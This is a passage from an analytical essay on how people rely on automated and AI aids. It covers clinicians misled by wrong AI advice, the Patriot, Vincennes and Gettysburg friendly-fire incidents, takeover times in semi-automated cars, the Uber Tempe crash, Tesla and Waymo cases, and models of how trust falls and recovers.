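Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be better than commands in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. A likely reason is that a pilot who reads about ice on the tailplane still has to work out the response, and may notice while doing so that the aircraft is not behaving as it should, whereas a command removes that step. But each group had only nine pilots, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Where an operator has only a second or two to act, the time a command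 saves may matter more than the chance to notice a problem.

### Doctors with wrong advice

Wrong suggestions can mislead doctors even though they usually have more time than pilots and can examine the patient or the scan for themselves. In a 2023 study in *Radiology*, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestions were right, about 80 per cent of the radiologists' assessments were correct at every level of experience. When the suggestions were wrong, the least experienced radiologists were correct about 20 per cent of the time and the most experienced 46 per cent.

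In an experiment published in *JAMA* the same year, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explaining the basis for the advice helps doctors. They asked 457 hospital clinicians to judge whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Each clinician read several case descriptions, some with predictions from an ordinary AI model and some from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. For example, one biased model always diagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw an explanation, which highlighted the areas of the chest X-ray that had supposedly influenced the model.

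Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73 per cent accurate. The ordinary model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and by 4.4 with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 with them, but the difference between those two falls was not statistically significant. Clinicians could have noticed the bias from the explanations, which highlighted parts of the image that were irrelevant to the diagnosis. But they had to know what a sound explanation would look like and be willing to reject the model when its explanation looked wrong.

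A chatbot's fluent explanations may make its wrong answers more persuasive. In a 2025 randomised trial, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases and let them consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. All the doctors had completed at least 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. One group received correct advice on every case, while the other received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six. The first group scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning and the second scored 73.3 per cent.

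The trial shows that the doctors were still susceptible to wrong advice after training. But it had no group without AI, and the doctors who received errors also lost the benefit of correct advice on those three cases, so the gap between the groups does not show how much worse they did than they would have done alone. The researchers inserted the errors themselves, so the result does not show how often current models make them.

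Alberdi and colleagues (2009) argue that several different mechanisms produce these errors, although words such as "over-reliance" can make them sound like a single failing in the user. They also argue that the usual responses, training and new procedures, do not address all of these mechanisms. A radiologist who never looks at part of an image because the computer has not marked it needs a different remedy from one who sees a shadow but dismisses it because of the computer's answer.

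### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

Patriot is the US Army's system for shooting down missiles and aircraft. It tracks objects by radar, classifies them and guides interceptors towards targets. According to MIT Technology Review, its operators see the computer's conclusions as icons on a screen. In automatic mode, Patriot can fire without any action by the crew, although they can stop it. In semi-automatic mode, it identifies threats and the crew decide whether to fire.

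On the night of 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to its base, killing both crew members. According to *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026), the US investigators concluded that the Patriot system had identified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters, and that the battery's crew fired in self-defence. The aircraft's "identification friend or foe" (IFF) equipment, which automatically answers coded radio queries from friendly forces, was probably not working.

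The British investigators criticised the criteria Patriot used to recognise anti-radiation missiles. The criteria were broad enough to cover many types of missile found around the world, and the Tornado met them as it descended towards its base. But nobody expected Iraq to use anti-radiation missiles there, so p in the base-rate formula was close to zero and almost any such label was bound to be wrong. Shukla writes that a deliberate pause could have given the system time to correct its classification, or the crew time to check it by other means.

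The crew had few other ways to identify the Tornado. The British defence minister's report (quoted in The Register, 2004) described inexperienced troops who relied heavily on technology and lacked equipment that could have helped. On 2 April, Patriot missiles also shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Friendly aircraft made up 18 per cent of Patriot's engagements in the campaign, a rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable.

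The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot a substantial success against ballistic missiles but noted that coalition aircraft had flown some 41,000 sorties in an area with about 60 Patriot units. Units had so many chances to observe friendly aircraft that even a very rare error was likely to happen eventually. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* argues that automation on this scale would have made more sense under heavy missile attack than in a war where the coalition soon controlled the skies.

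SpaceNews reports that the Board found Patriot too autonomous and wanted operators to have a larger role in choosing targets. The Board also found that the identification equipment performed poorly and that the system could not combine its radar data with data from other sensors. The weakness in identification was "not exactly a surprise", according to a passage quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had found the will to fix it.

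Kahn and colleagues note that in some of the incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, so a person had the final decision and still approved firing at a track that the system had misidentified. Army guidance made automatic operation the default, and training consisted largely of rote drills. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), operators had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied". In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley drew on 35 years of work with the system to argue that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated.

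*Machine Failing* (2024) emphasises the software more. It attributes the malfunction to a gap between the soldiers who used Patriot and the contractors who wrote its code, and argues that a better organisational culture in the Army would not have prevented it. The two explanations are more compatible than this suggests. Better training might have led a crew to doubt the icon for an anti-radiation missile, but the Board's findings show that Patriot gave crews little independent evidence to check it against.

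### The USS Vincennes

The crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes had better information when they shot down Iran Air Flight 655 on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian boats in the Persian Gulf at the time. Its Aegis combat system, which combines radar, computers and missiles much as Patriot does, had tracked the aircraft correctly. Aegis showed the aircraft climbing and identified it as civilian, according to Kahn and colleagues, but the crew reported a descending military aircraft.

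The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Intelligence had warned of one that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, the year before. Under that stress, they appear to have interpreted the readings as signs of the attack they expected. The aircraft's climb was easy to miss because the display gave its altitude as a number without showing whether it was rising or falling. The crew had to compare readings over time to see that the aircraft was climbing.

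Kahn and colleagues use the Vincennes case to show the danger of a bias against automation, since the Navy trained its Aegis crews to rely on their own judgement more than the Army trained its Patriot crews. But there is little evidence that the crew considered the system's data and rejected it. They seem to have believed they were acting on what it showed. Automation bias also explains the case poorly, because a crew that simply accepted the system's output would not have fired. *Machine Failing* counts the Vincennes among the accidents in which decisions about software development were central.

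### The USS Gettysburg

In December 2024, another Aegis cruiser fired on friendly aircraft. This time, equipment was faulty and the crew also overlooked evidence. The USS Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman and its escorts in the Red Sea. Houthi forces in Yemen had fired drones and cruise missiles at the ships for several hours that night. At about 23:25 GMT on 21 December (22 December local time), the Gettysburg fired two missiles at F/A-18F Super Hornets returning to the carrier.

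The cruiser's crew mistook two friendly jets for anti-ship cruise missiles and fired a missile at each. The two crew members of one jet ejected before the missile hit it. The other missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the second jet. The cruiser also tracked a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it.

The Navy published its investigation in December 2025 after redacting much of it. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the Gettysburg's systems labelled the jets "unknown" instead of "friendly", and the crew believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes problems with nearly every source of information that could have corrected these errors.

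| Source of information | Its condition that night |
|---|---|
| IFF, which queries aircraft | Failed intermittently, sometimes showing stale data or failing to match replies to tracks |
| Link 16, a radio network through which friendly units share their positions | Down from about 18:00 until just after 21:00, after weeks of poor performance |
| The ship's own radar | Reduced coverage while a helicopter was landing, until shortly before the ship fired |
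| E-2D Hawkeye, a radar aircraft overhead | Had problems with its radar |

Shukla writes that the ship's log recorded an average of 11 IFF faults a day in the preceding week, and that the crew had to reset the system five times in the last five hours without reporting this to their superiors. The Washington Times (2025) reports that a new watch, whose members did not know about the fault, took over while the jets were on their way back.

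This fault made an "unknown" result weaker evidence that an aircraft was hostile. In the earlier example, 1 aircraft in 200 is hostile, and we can assume that hostile aircraft never answer an IFF query. If the equipment works and only 1 friendly aircraft in 100 fails to answer, an aircraft that does not answer has about a 33 per cent chance of being hostile. If the equipment misses half of all friendly replies, the chance is about 1 per cent. Hostile objects were much more common in the Red Sea that night, so the real chances were higher, but the fault would have weakened the evidence in the same way. The new watch had no reason to give an "unknown" result less weight.

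A 1991 Navy training manual, which Kahn and colleagues quote, warned Aegis crews that IFF might malfunction. It advised them to send aircraft to look at a contact that did not answer, but to assume it was an enemy if time was short. Crews who followed this rule could target a friendly aircraft because of an unreported IFF fault.

Even so, the crew had what investigators called "multiple data points" that should have identified the jets as friendly. The first jet had slowed to 300 knots, was descending through 2,000 feet and had checked in with the carrier's approach controllers. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes the investigators' conclusion that personnel across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the incident. The investigators called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent".

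That conclusion may partly reflect hindsight. By Shukla's timeline, the Gettysburg detected the two tracks at 23:23 and announced that it was engaging one of them at 23:24. The relevant information was also spread among different people. The carrier's controllers knew that a jet was coming in to land, but the people deciding whether to fire had not registered this. Elsewhere in the strike group, a staff lawyer noticed friendly symbols on what others had identified as a missile, and somebody called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Nobody in the group's command ordered a ceasefire for almost five minutes.

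Part of the reason was that the strike group worked by "command by negation", under which a subordinate may act unless a superior objects. Shukla argues that this suits a force whose equipment is working, and that known faults in IFF and Link 16 called for tighter control. But the strike group's commanders did not know how bad the Gettysburg's IFF was. The ship had also operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days and had not helped plan that day's strike, so its crew had little basis for knowing which aircraft would return and when.

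Accounts of the investigation differ in how much they blame the crew. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's official summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and poor cohesion across the group, but does not mention equipment. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) reports that investigators also criticised the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. The full report identified the faulty equipment and attributed the error partly to a "false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working.

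The ship's company as a whole can fairly be said to have over-relied on the system, because some members knew about the faults and did not tell others, but this is less fair to the watch that had just come on duty. The Navy later found that the software problem behind the IFF faults affected ships across the fleet, and told reporters that it had spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis.

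## Taking over, or being consulted, at short notice

The crew of the Gettysburg had about a minute between detecting the two jets and engaging one of them. A driver who has to take over from a partly automated car may have only a few seconds. A car with "Level 2" automation steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road, ready to intervene at any moment. At Level 3, the driver may do something else until the car signals them to take over.

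In a takeover, the driver has to notice an alert or a road hazard, work out whether the car will deal with it, choose whether to brake or steer, and then act, which may require putting down a phone and finding the pedal first. A delay in any step leaves less time for the rest.

### The time budget

The time budget runs from the first sign of trouble until the car would hit the obstacle if nobody did anything. Suppose that a car is travelling at speed v, that the driver takes t seconds to start braking, and that the brakes then slow the car at a rate a. The car covers a distance vt before it starts to slow down and v²/2a while it slows, so the driver can stop in time only if the budget is at least

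t + v/2a.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 experiments and found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, measured from the alert or the event to the driver's first response. At 120 km/h, a car covers 91 metres in that time. Firm braking at 7 metres per second squared takes another 79 metres. The driver therefore needs 170 metres to stop, a distance the car would cover in 5.1 seconds at its original speed.

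Small delays are dangerous because the car is still moving at full speed. In the experiments, holding a phone or other device delayed drivers by an average of 1.33 seconds. If an obstacle is 170 metres away and the driver takes that much longer than average, the car will hit it at about 90 km/h. The other main effects are listed below, with the distance each represents at 120 km/h.

| Comparison | Difference in average takeover time | Distance at 120 km/h |
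|---|---|---|
| Holding a device, compared with not holding one | 1.33 seconds longer | 44 metres |
| Eyes closed, compared with alert and without another task | 1.19 seconds longer | 40 metres |
| Long time budget, compared with a short one | 1.35 seconds longer | 45 metres |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | 1.00 second shorter | 33 metres |
| Any alert, compared with none | 0.58 seconds shorter | 19 metres |
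| Alert by sound or vibration, compared with a visual alert alone | 1.41 seconds shorter | 47 metres |

The results for closed eyes and for the type of alert each come from five or fewer studies. The effect of the time budget suggests that people take longer to respond when they have more time, so the average does not measure how fast they could respond if they had to. But a driver on a real road may face a first emergency without practice, and first takeovers took one second longer than second takeovers.

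Average takeover times also understate how long the slowest drivers need. Zhang and colleagues found that times varied more between drivers in conditions where the average was longer, so a warning time that suits the average driver will be too short for many others. They summarise earlier reviews in which researchers judged less than 7 seconds too short for a fully distracted driver and 10 seconds adequate. At 120 km/h, a car travels 333 metres in 10 seconds, so its sensors would have to detect the problem from at least that far away.

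The size of the benefit from alerts is uncertain. In another meta-analysis of 51 studies, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, takeover times were about 65 per cent shorter with alerts, whereas the 0.58-second benefit in the table is about a fifth of the average takeover time. The two analyses also differ on whether other traffic slows drivers' responses or speeds them up. Nearly all the studies in the larger analysis used simulators, and only five used a real car.

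### Eyes on the road, hands on the wheel

Drivers who are watching the road may still respond late when the car is driving. In the simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers made their first relevant manoeuvre later with Level 2 automation than when they drove themselves, and had less time left before a collision. Most acted ahead of the hazard when driving manually.

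*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports a test-track experiment with 106 Volvo Cars employees. Each participant sat at the wheel of a self-driving car that followed another vehicle at up to 70 km/h. After the car had driven nearly faultlessly for about 30 minutes, the vehicle in front swerved around a stationary dummy car or a full rubbish bag, leaving the participant about three seconds to respond.

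In the first experiment, 30 people got only brief instructions to supervise the car, which braked by itself for the obstacle. More than a third of them looked away from the road for over eight seconds at a time, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. The other 76 people got fuller instructions and reminders to pay attention, and their car did not brake for the obstacle. The reminders made people watch the road much more, but 21 of the 76 still crashed with their eyes on the obstacle.

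Some participants crashed despite training and reminders. Before the third experiment, 60 participants were taught in a half-hour class that the car would not detect objects in the road and that they would have to brake or steer. Half of them were also reminded to keep their hands on the wheel. Nine of those 30 crashed, including seven who had their hands on the wheel shortly beforehand. Of the other 30, who were reminded only to look at the road, seven crashed.

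Most of those who crashed in that experiment said they had realised too late that they needed to act. They had noticed the obstacle but wrongly predicted what the car would do. One recalled thinking that the car "might handle this". In the second experiment, the car had already shown that it was fallible by drifting out of its lane 15 minutes before the obstacle appeared. Six of the 16 participants did nothing about the drift, and five later hit the rubbish bag.

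Waiting to see what the car will do is a poor strategy. At 70 km/h, a car that brakes at 5.5 metres per second squared, the maximum rate in the first experiment, can start braking as late as 1.8 seconds before impact and still stop in time. Until then, it behaves exactly like a car that will never brake. A driver who waits that long to find out can no longer stop by braking at the same rate.

People who crashed rated their trust in the car at 6.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.8 for those who did not. But they gave these ratings afterwards, when trust was a convenient explanation for crashing. Some participants knew they were in a controlled test and thought a collision would probably be harmless. Two of the five who hit the bag in the second experiment said they had decided not to intervene. The crash rate on a public road could therefore be quite different. The experiments show that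 a system that checks a driver's eyes and hands can fail to detect that the driver is not going to act.

### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving system, and one operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes how the system classified the woman as the vehicle approached at about 44 mph.

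| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between not moving and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the Volvo's lane |
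| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the Volvo's path |

Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions, so it could not detect that the object was steadily crossing the road. When a classification lasted a little longer, the software predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. It never classified the woman as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

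The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder or more abruptly than set limits. The software then held off braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms could make the vehicle brake violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the operator got no alert when it began.

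The software was designed to brake hard after the delay only if it could still prevent the collision. Since it could not, it sounded an alert and started to plan a gradual slowdown 0.2 seconds before impact, when the vehicle was less than four metres from the woman. The operator began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact, with the vehicle travelling at 39 mph.

An alert at the start of the delay would probably have come too late as well, because 1.2 seconds is less than half the average takeover time. But braking at 7 metres per second squared from that moment would have cut the impact speed to under 20 mph. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking while its system was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere and their braking commands could conflict. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements, assuming that its sensors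 worked perfectly. Its automatic braking avoided her in 17 of them, and its warning came 2.5 seconds before impact.

The operator's phone streamed a television show throughout the trip, against company rules, and she spent about a third of the time the vehicle was moving looking down towards it. She looked down again six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before impact. She told investigators that she had been attending to the system's tablet, but its records showed that she had not touched it and it had displayed no alerts.

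Investigators worked out that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to respond in time to prevent the collision. The NTSB concluded that such a driver would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity. It said the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone.

The Board also listed Uber's poor assessment of risks, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. The unit had no safety division or dedicated safety manager. About five months before the crash, it had cut the number of operators in each vehicle from two to one, so the remaining operator had to both watch the road and record unusual events on a tablet.

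Uber had reason to know that operators might stop watching. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 of them breaking its phone rule, dismissed nine and retrained the others. Yet supervisors rarely looked at video from the cameras facing the operators, and the investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash. The hazard was also familiar, because Uber's vehicles had driven the route about 50,000 times and operators regularly encountered people crossing outside crosswalks.

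The operator's distraction was prolonged and deliberate, and the company's failings do not excuse it. But Uber had removed other protections and relied mainly on the operator's attention in an emergency, without checking whether the operator was paying attention. The Board also listed the woman's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as contributing factors.

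Before it resumed testing in December 2018, Uber put a second person back in each vehicle and added a camera system that chimes when the driver looks away for several seconds. It also removed the one-second delay, kept the Volvo's own emergency braking on, and changed the software to remember an object's earlier positions when its classification changes. In Uber's simulation, the new software detected the woman 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time.

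### Tesla's missing warnings and stopped cars

Fog makes a takeover harder because it can hide the obstacle from both the driver and the car's cameras. In 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation into Tesla's self-driving feature. In several crashes in fog or similar conditions, the feature had not warned drivers to take over. According to the Associated Press's *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026), NHTSA raised the investigation to an "engineering analysis" in spring 2026, which could lead to a recall of 3.2 million vehicles. Tesla now calls the feature Full Self-Driving (Supervised), and drivers must watch the road and be ready to take over at any time.

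In fog, an alert about the obstacle itself can come too late. If visibility is 100 metres, a car at 120 km/h reaches an obstacle three seconds after it comes into view, but an average takeover and stop takes 5.1 seconds. At that visibility, the driver could stop in time only at speeds below about 83 km/h. The car would therefore have to slow down or alert the driver when visibility deteriorates, before any obstacle comes into view.

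A car that stops for no apparent reason puts other drivers at risk as well as its own. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two cases in which a Tesla stopped this way and its driver died. The website Electrek had matched both cases to reports that Tesla filed with the regulator. On 6 October 2025, a Model 3 stopped in the centre lane of a motorway in Seminole County, Florida, and a lorry knocked it into another lorry. On 31 October, another Model 3 stopped on a motorway in Mesa, Arizona, and a pickup truck hit it from behind.

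Tesla's reports list driver assistance as "verified engaged" in both cases. TechRadar's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD face fresh scrutiny after two fatal freeway crashes* explains that this means the system was engaged within 30 seconds of impact. This does not show that the system stopped the car. The driver may have braked, for example, or the system may have stopped because the driver was not responding. Tesla redacted the crash descriptions and software versions as confidential business information, so the public cannot tell which explanation is right or whether the drivers had any warning.

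Drivers' accounts are not a reliable substitute for such data. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 drove down a residential street in Katy, Texas, at more than 70 mph and crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on. According to the Associated Press, the NTSB's preliminary report found that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. *Preliminary NTSB findings* (McClenagan, 2026) states that this agreed with local law enforcement's findings.

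The driver may have believed what he told police. He could have switched the software on without realising that his foot had overridden it, which would be a mode error, or he could have pressed the accelerator when he meant to brake. The participant who had fallen asleep in the Volvo experiments made that mistake when asked to brake. The position of the pedal does not show what the driver intended. Even so, anyone who relied on his statement alone would have counted the crash as a software failure.

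### Questions from driverless cars

A fully driverless car has nobody in the driver's seat to take over, but it may still need human help. Companies employ remote assistance staff, who give a car information or advice when its software cannot resolve a situation. Unlike in a takeover, the software still does the driving. The car can usually stop while it waits, so the staff should have more time than a driver in an emergency, but they have to judge the scene from a distance.

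On 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo robotaxi approaching from the opposite direction stopped, as Texas law requires. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car's software then sent a remote agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt.

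In this case, human advice turned a correct decision by the software into a wrong one. The NTSB's preliminary account gives the question and the answer, but not what images the agent saw, how long they took to reply or why they were wrong. Four human drivers had already passed the bus when the agent replied. If the agent could see those drivers, their passing may have suggested that traffic did not have to stop.

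The wording of the question may also have contributed, because it asked both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on. The software could not determine which part the "No" referred to. An agent who saw a bus but could not make out its lights would have needed a way to say so.

Even accurate agents will give many wrong answers of this kind if the signals are on in most of the cases they see. Suppose the signals are on in 900 of 1,000 such cases, and agents answer correctly 98 per cent of the time. They will wrongly answer "No" in 18 of the 900 cases and rightly answer "No" in 98 of the other 100, so about 16 per cent of their "No" answers will be wrong. Since waiting for a bus does little harm and passing one could kill a child, the software should require more than a single "No" before it drives on.

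Remote staff's answers may not explain the wider pattern of violations. Austin's school district has reported at least 19 violations by Waymo cars around its buses, according to School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report*, but the 12 January case is the only one for which the NTSB has described a remote agent's answer. A month before that case, Waymo had announced a recall to update the software of 3,067 vehicles. The NTSB is still investigating and has since added a case from 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

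Remote staff also help after a crash. When a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries, the car braked without human help. A remote agent then called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. Neither task required a response within a second or two, which a remote agent could hardly have given.

The time agents have for each question depends on how many questions they receive. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) investigated seven companies and found that their practices varied widely. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Waymo told the senator it has about 70 agents on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars. None of the seven companies disclosed how often staff intervene. The companies also set their own limits for safe network delay.

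Waymo's figures imply about 43 cars per agent. If each car sent one question an hour and each answer took 30 seconds, agents would be busy about 36 per cent of the time. At three questions per car an hour, they could not keep up. A single event can also leave many cars needing help at once. With 70 agents and 30 seconds per answer, 700 simultaneous questions would take five minutes to clear. School Bus Fleet reported that hundreds of Waymo cars stalled at junctions and blocked emergency vehicles during a power cut in San Francisco, but did not report whether the cars were waiting for remote staff.

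## How a surprise changes later reliance

After a surprise, the operator usually has to keep working with the same system, and can err either by abandoning it when it is still useful or by continuing to follow it when it has visibly failed. The right choice depends on the cause of the surprise. Even a sound system makes occasional errors, but an error may also be the first sign of a lasting fault, and if the system is opaque, the operator cannot look inside to find out which it is.

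Suppose that a diagnostic aid is right 95 per cent of the time when it is working properly and half the time when it is damaged. Its user is right 80 per cent of the time without it and initially thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that it is damaged. Bayes' rule, also used in the earlier example of "hostile" labels, gives these results.

| Wrong answers in a row | Chance that the aid is damaged | Chance that its next answer is right | Better choice |
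|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 95% | Follow the aid |
| 1 | 9% | 91% | Follow the aid |
| 2 | 50% | 72% | Work alone |
| 3 | 91% | 54% | Work alone |

A user who stops using the aid after one wrong answer loses about 11 percentage points of accuracy, and one who still follows it after three loses about 26. But a user who initially thought there was a 10 per cent chance that the aid was unreliable should stop using it after the first error. Two sensible people can therefore respond differently to the same surprise, unless they learn what caused it.

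### How trust falls and recovers

People revise their trust gradually. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) describes four experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant, in which operators could use automatic controllers or run the process by hand. In the first experiment, which Lee and Neville Moray also published as a journal article that year, both temporary and continuous faults affected operators' trust over several trials, not just the one in which the fault appeared.

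A simple model shows how such a delay can arise. Let trust, T, lie between 0 and 1, and let each run of the plant move it a fraction k of the way towards the latest result, x, which is 1 for a good run and 0 for a failed one:

new T = T + k(x − T).

If k is 0.3 and trust starts at 0.9, one failed run lowers trust to 0.63. Four good runs then bring it back above 0.9. If the fault continues instead, trust falls to 0.44 after the second failed run and 0.31 after the third.

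How much Lee's operators used the automation was related to both their trust in it and their confidence in their own manual control. A statistical model based on these two factors and each person's general bias for or against automation accounted for between 61 and 87 per cent of the variation in their use of the three controllers. The relationship held in another experiment with different faults. It does not prove that trust drives use, since switching to manual control may itself lead people to report less trust.

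If it does, one fault can have lasting effects. Suppose the operator in the example switches to manual control whenever trust falls below a self-confidence of 0.7. The first failed run lowers trust to 0.63, so the operator switches. A single good run would raise it to 0.74, but the automation is now off, so the operator sees no good runs and may never find out that the automation was sound. Continuing to use faulty automation, by contrast, at least gives the operator further evidence against it. A designer could prevent this problem by letting the automation run in the background and showing what it would have done.

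Lee also found that operators monitored automation more often when they did not trust it. A moderate loss of trust can therefore be useful if the operator responds by checking the system more rather than switching it off.

### Knowing why an aid makes mistakes

In three studies reported in *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003), students judged whether slides of terrain at a US Army base showed a camouflaged soldier, with advice from an automated aid. They considered the aid trustworthy at first. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted and abandoned it, even when it was reliable.

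The exception was students who learned why the aid might err. They trusted it and relied on it more. In the table's terms, the explanation may have persuaded them that a wrong answer was an ordinary slip and not a sign of damage. But it also increased their reliance when the aid did not deserve it. A user who knows why an aid errs may still not know how often it does, and the students apparently did not keep the two apart.

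People can also trust a robot too much, even after seeing it perform badly. In a Georgia Tech experiment reported in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), each of 26 participants first followed a guide robot in an ordinary navigation task, which the robot performed badly for half of them. Minutes later, the experimenters released artificial smoke and set off fire alarms. All 26 participants followed the robot's directions, although they could have left the way they had come in.

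In The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, Robinette explained that the team had expected some people, but not everyone, to follow the robot. The researchers concluded that robots in dangerous situations must either work perfectly or clearly indicate when they are malfunctioning. The second option may be harder than it sounds, since 13 of the people who followed the robot had just watched it malfunction. A faulty robot would probably have to stop giving directions.

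The group had only 13 members, and if four people in five would follow such a robot, all 13 would still do so about one time in 18. Some participants may also have guessed that the fire was not real, or assumed that the university would not let a robot lead them into danger. Because everyone followed the robot, the experiment could not detect whether those who had seen it fail lost some trust in it, but not enough to stop following it.

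Lee's work on self-confidence suggests why the students viewing the Fort Sill slides behaved differently from the people who followed the robot through smoke. The students could search a picture for themselves, so they had an alternative to an aid they doubted. A person in an unfamiliar building, with an alarm sounding, may doubt the robot but doubt their own sense of direction more. If so, people could have followed the robot without trusting it much, and its designers could do more good by making the nearest exit easy to see than by lowering people's trust in the robot.

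### A robot that leaves the planned route

A system that surprises people may have departed from the plan for a good reason. *The Journey or the Destination* (Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues, 2024) tested how people judge such a departure, and separated the effect of explaining it from the effect of its outcome.

In a virtual military mission, 82 people, mostly university students, closely followed a four-legged robot to a place where a helicopter would drop supplies. Along the way, they counted red and blue barrels that might be bombs. They had all watched a video of the planned route and completed a training mission in which the robot followed that route and crossed a river by a bridge. On the main mission, the robot turned off the route before the river came into view.

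The robot gave half the participants spoken updates throughout, including a message at the turn that the river had dried up and a faster route was available. The other half heard nothing from it. At the riverbed, on-screen text told half of each group that they had crossed and arrived two minutes early, and told the rest that quicksand had blocked the way and they had missed the supply drop.

The participants rated the robot's trustworthiness on a seven-point scale before the turn, after it, shortly before the result and after the result. Their ratings fell when the robot turned without explanation, but not when it explained the turn. Just after the turn, ratings were on average 1.2 points higher with an explanation than without one, and the difference was still 0.8 points at the end of the mission.

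The mission's result affected ratings at least as much as the robot's explanation did. After reading the result, participants whose mission had succeeded rated the robot 1.6 points higher than those whose mission had failed. The result changed the ratings by about the same amount with or without an explanation, although Kox and colleagues had expected an explanation to reduce the effect of a failure. Final ratings did not differ significantly between a silent robot that succeeded and an explaining robot that failed.

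In the missions that failed, the explanation was wrong because the river had not fully dried up. Participants could not see the river when they heard the explanation, so it preserved their trust equally well whether the decision was good or bad. As with the camouflaged soldiers, an explanation raised trust without helping people judge whether the system deserved it.

The study compared speech with silence, so some of the benefit could have come from hearing a voice. That seems unlikely to be the main reason, since routine updates on the training mission had made no difference to trust. The updates also did not increase participants' reported workload or affect how well they counted the barrels. A bigger limitation is that participants had to stay with the robot whatever they thought of it, so the study measured their opinions of the robot and cannot show whether an explanation would have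 stopped people from overruling it.

### When an update moves the errors

Experience that was accurate when users gained it can also mislead them later. A doctor may learn over several months where an AI model is reliable, and then the developer replaces the model. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) argue in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* that an update which makes the model more accurate can still make the person and model less accurate as a team, if the update conflicts with what the user has learned.

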